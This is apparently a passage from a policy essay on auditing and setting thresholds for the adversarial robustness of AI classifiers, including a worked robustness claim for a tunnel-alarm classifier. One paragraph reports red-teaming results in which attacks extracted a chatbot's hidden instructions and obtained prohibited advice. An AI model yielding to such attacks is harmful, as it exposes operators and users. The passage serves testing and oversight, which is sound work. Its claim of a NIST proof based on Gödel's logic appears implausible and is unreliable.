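The baseline is the robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop the provider will accept. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once there is one, a harmonised standard. With a baseline of 81%, a tolerance of five percentage points and a floor of 70%, the threshold is 76%, because the baseline minus the tolerance is above the floor. Software compares the measured score with the threshold before each release, and stores all three inputs with their sources so that an assessor can dispute them.

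Under this formula, a provider can lower its threshold by claiming less. If it claimed only 75%, the threshold would fall to 70%. Only the floor limits how far the threshold can fall, and there is no agreed floor for adversarial accuracy. A second check, that the threshold is no lower than the floor, can't fail if the provider has used the formula correctly. The floor and the measured score must also come from the same attack. Otherwise, a provider could use its FGSM accuracy to meet a floor based on AutoAttack.

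Paul and Nandy tested their method on two generative systems, not on image classifiers. On one of these, a chatbot, the method took 18 hours to find the same eight problems that a manual audit found in 72. Attacks extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions in 23% of attempts and obtained prohibited advice in 8%. Paul and Nandy report that both rates exceeded the threshold, but they give neither the threshold nor the inputs to the formula, although they ask providers to record this information.

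They accept that the choice of threshold remains subjective, but reply that an assessor can challenge a recorded choice more easily than one hidden in a script. This is an advantage if an outside assessor reads the record, but in a self-assessment the provider may be the only reader.

For Owotogbe and colleagues, an audit starts with an explicit claim that a particular system will behave acceptably under stated conditions, and the auditor judges whether the evidence supports it. The researchers derived 43 requirements for such audits from 74 studies, asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and added a 44th in response to comments. About 81% of the ratings were favourable.

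Several of these requirements would have improved the tunnel filing. The provider would have had to justify any disturbance it left out, and the auditor would have added tests where one method wasn't enough. The audit would also have needed an independent reviewer with sufficient access to the system, because an auditor who can only send images and read the scores can run Square Attack, for example, but can't run PGD on the network's own gradients.

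Support in a survey doesn't show that these audits would catch bad systems. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real robustness audits, and only about 8% of the people they invited replied. A claim can also be explicit but weak. For example, an auditor could confirm the claim "at least 80% under FGSM at 2/255" for the tunnel classifier, because it is true on the test images.

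Under their definition of an audit, the auditor must also judge whether the evidence is adequate for the stated objective. If the objective is to resist attackers, an FGSM test alone isn't adequate, however carefully the provider describes it. The regulator should therefore set or at least approve the objective, so that the provider can't narrow it to fit the test.

Uniform thresholds would leave the least room for choosing an easy test. Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to use the same measures and acceptance rules for similar claims. A regulator could go further and require, for example, 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from every image classifier. Competing companies would face the same test, assessors would have less to argue about, and the public could compare the results. RobustBench already uses one fixed test for many networks.

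No single minimum score suits every classifier. The leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table has 73.71% accuracy under attack at a pixel budget of 8/255, so a minimum of 80% would reject every network there. A minimum low enough for the hardest tasks might be far too low for a surgical robot, and a pixel budget has no meaning for a loan application. Developers would also optimise for the test, and some changes to networks have already raised AutoAttack scores without making the networks more robust.

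Someone would also have to choose the required score, and the public can see little of how the standards bodies work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) describes a request for more openness from the organisations that draft the standards.

Supporters of uniform thresholds can answer most of these objections by grouping similar systems and giving each group its own budget and floor, which brings them close to the position of Tamponi and colleagues. The most workable arrangement is probably to require a common minimum attack for all image classifiers, set a budget and a floor for each domain, and record the reason for any exception. This would prevent the tunnel provider from relying on FGSM. An independent auditor would still have to design an adaptive attack for likely targets, because a common test can't anticipate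 every defence.

### The parts of an adequate robustness claim

A useful claim has to be specific enough that someone else could repeat the test and prove the claim wrong. The example below rewrites the tunnel provider's filing, with invented results.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | Version 4.1 of the classifier, including image resizing and the alarm rule, at the numerical precision used in the tunnel |
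| Behaviour | Sounds an alarm for a stopped vehicle or smoke, and not for a clear road |
| Perturbations | Changes of up to 2/255 to each pixel value (ℓ∞) in the camera images before resizing; excludes glare, dirt and changes to the scene, which have their own tests |
| Attack and settings | The full AutoAttack suite, then an attack that an independent team designed for this system with full access; an incident counts as missed if either attack prevents the alarm; the assessor has the code and all settings |
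| Criterion | Set before the test: alarms for at least 70% of attacked incidents, and false alarms for at most 2% of unaltered clips of a clear road |
| Uncertainty | Alarms for 73% of 2,000 separate incidents, with a 95% margin of error of about two points; false alarms for 1% of 5,000 separate clips, with a margin of about 0.3 points |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or earlier if the network, cameras, lighting or hardware changes, or if a stronger attack becomes known |

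The criterion limits false alarms as well as requiring detection, because a system that sounded the alarm continuously would detect every incident. The result meets the criterion even at the unfavourable end of each margin, with about 71% of incidents detected and 1.3% false alarms. The margins don't account for adversarial examples that both attacks missed, so 73% is an upper estimate of the system's robustness.

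The object includes the alarm rule because operators depend on the alarm, not on the label of a single image. Including it makes the test harder to run, because AutoAttack works on one image at a time. The independent team has to adapt the attack to sequences of images and check that the altered sequence prevents the alarm.

The claim needs an expiry condition because systems and attacks change. ISO/IEC would have developers repeat their tests during operation, more often where the risk is higher, using fresh data and the original thresholds. Owotogbe and colleagues also call for a new assessment when the data, users, attacks, model or conditions of use change. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's logic, in support of continuous monitoring and updating for AI security. A fixed date is still useful because providers may not notice every change. But if, after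 three months, someone publishes an attack that defeats the tunnel classifier, the provider should repeat the test then, even though the network is the same and the claim has nine months left.
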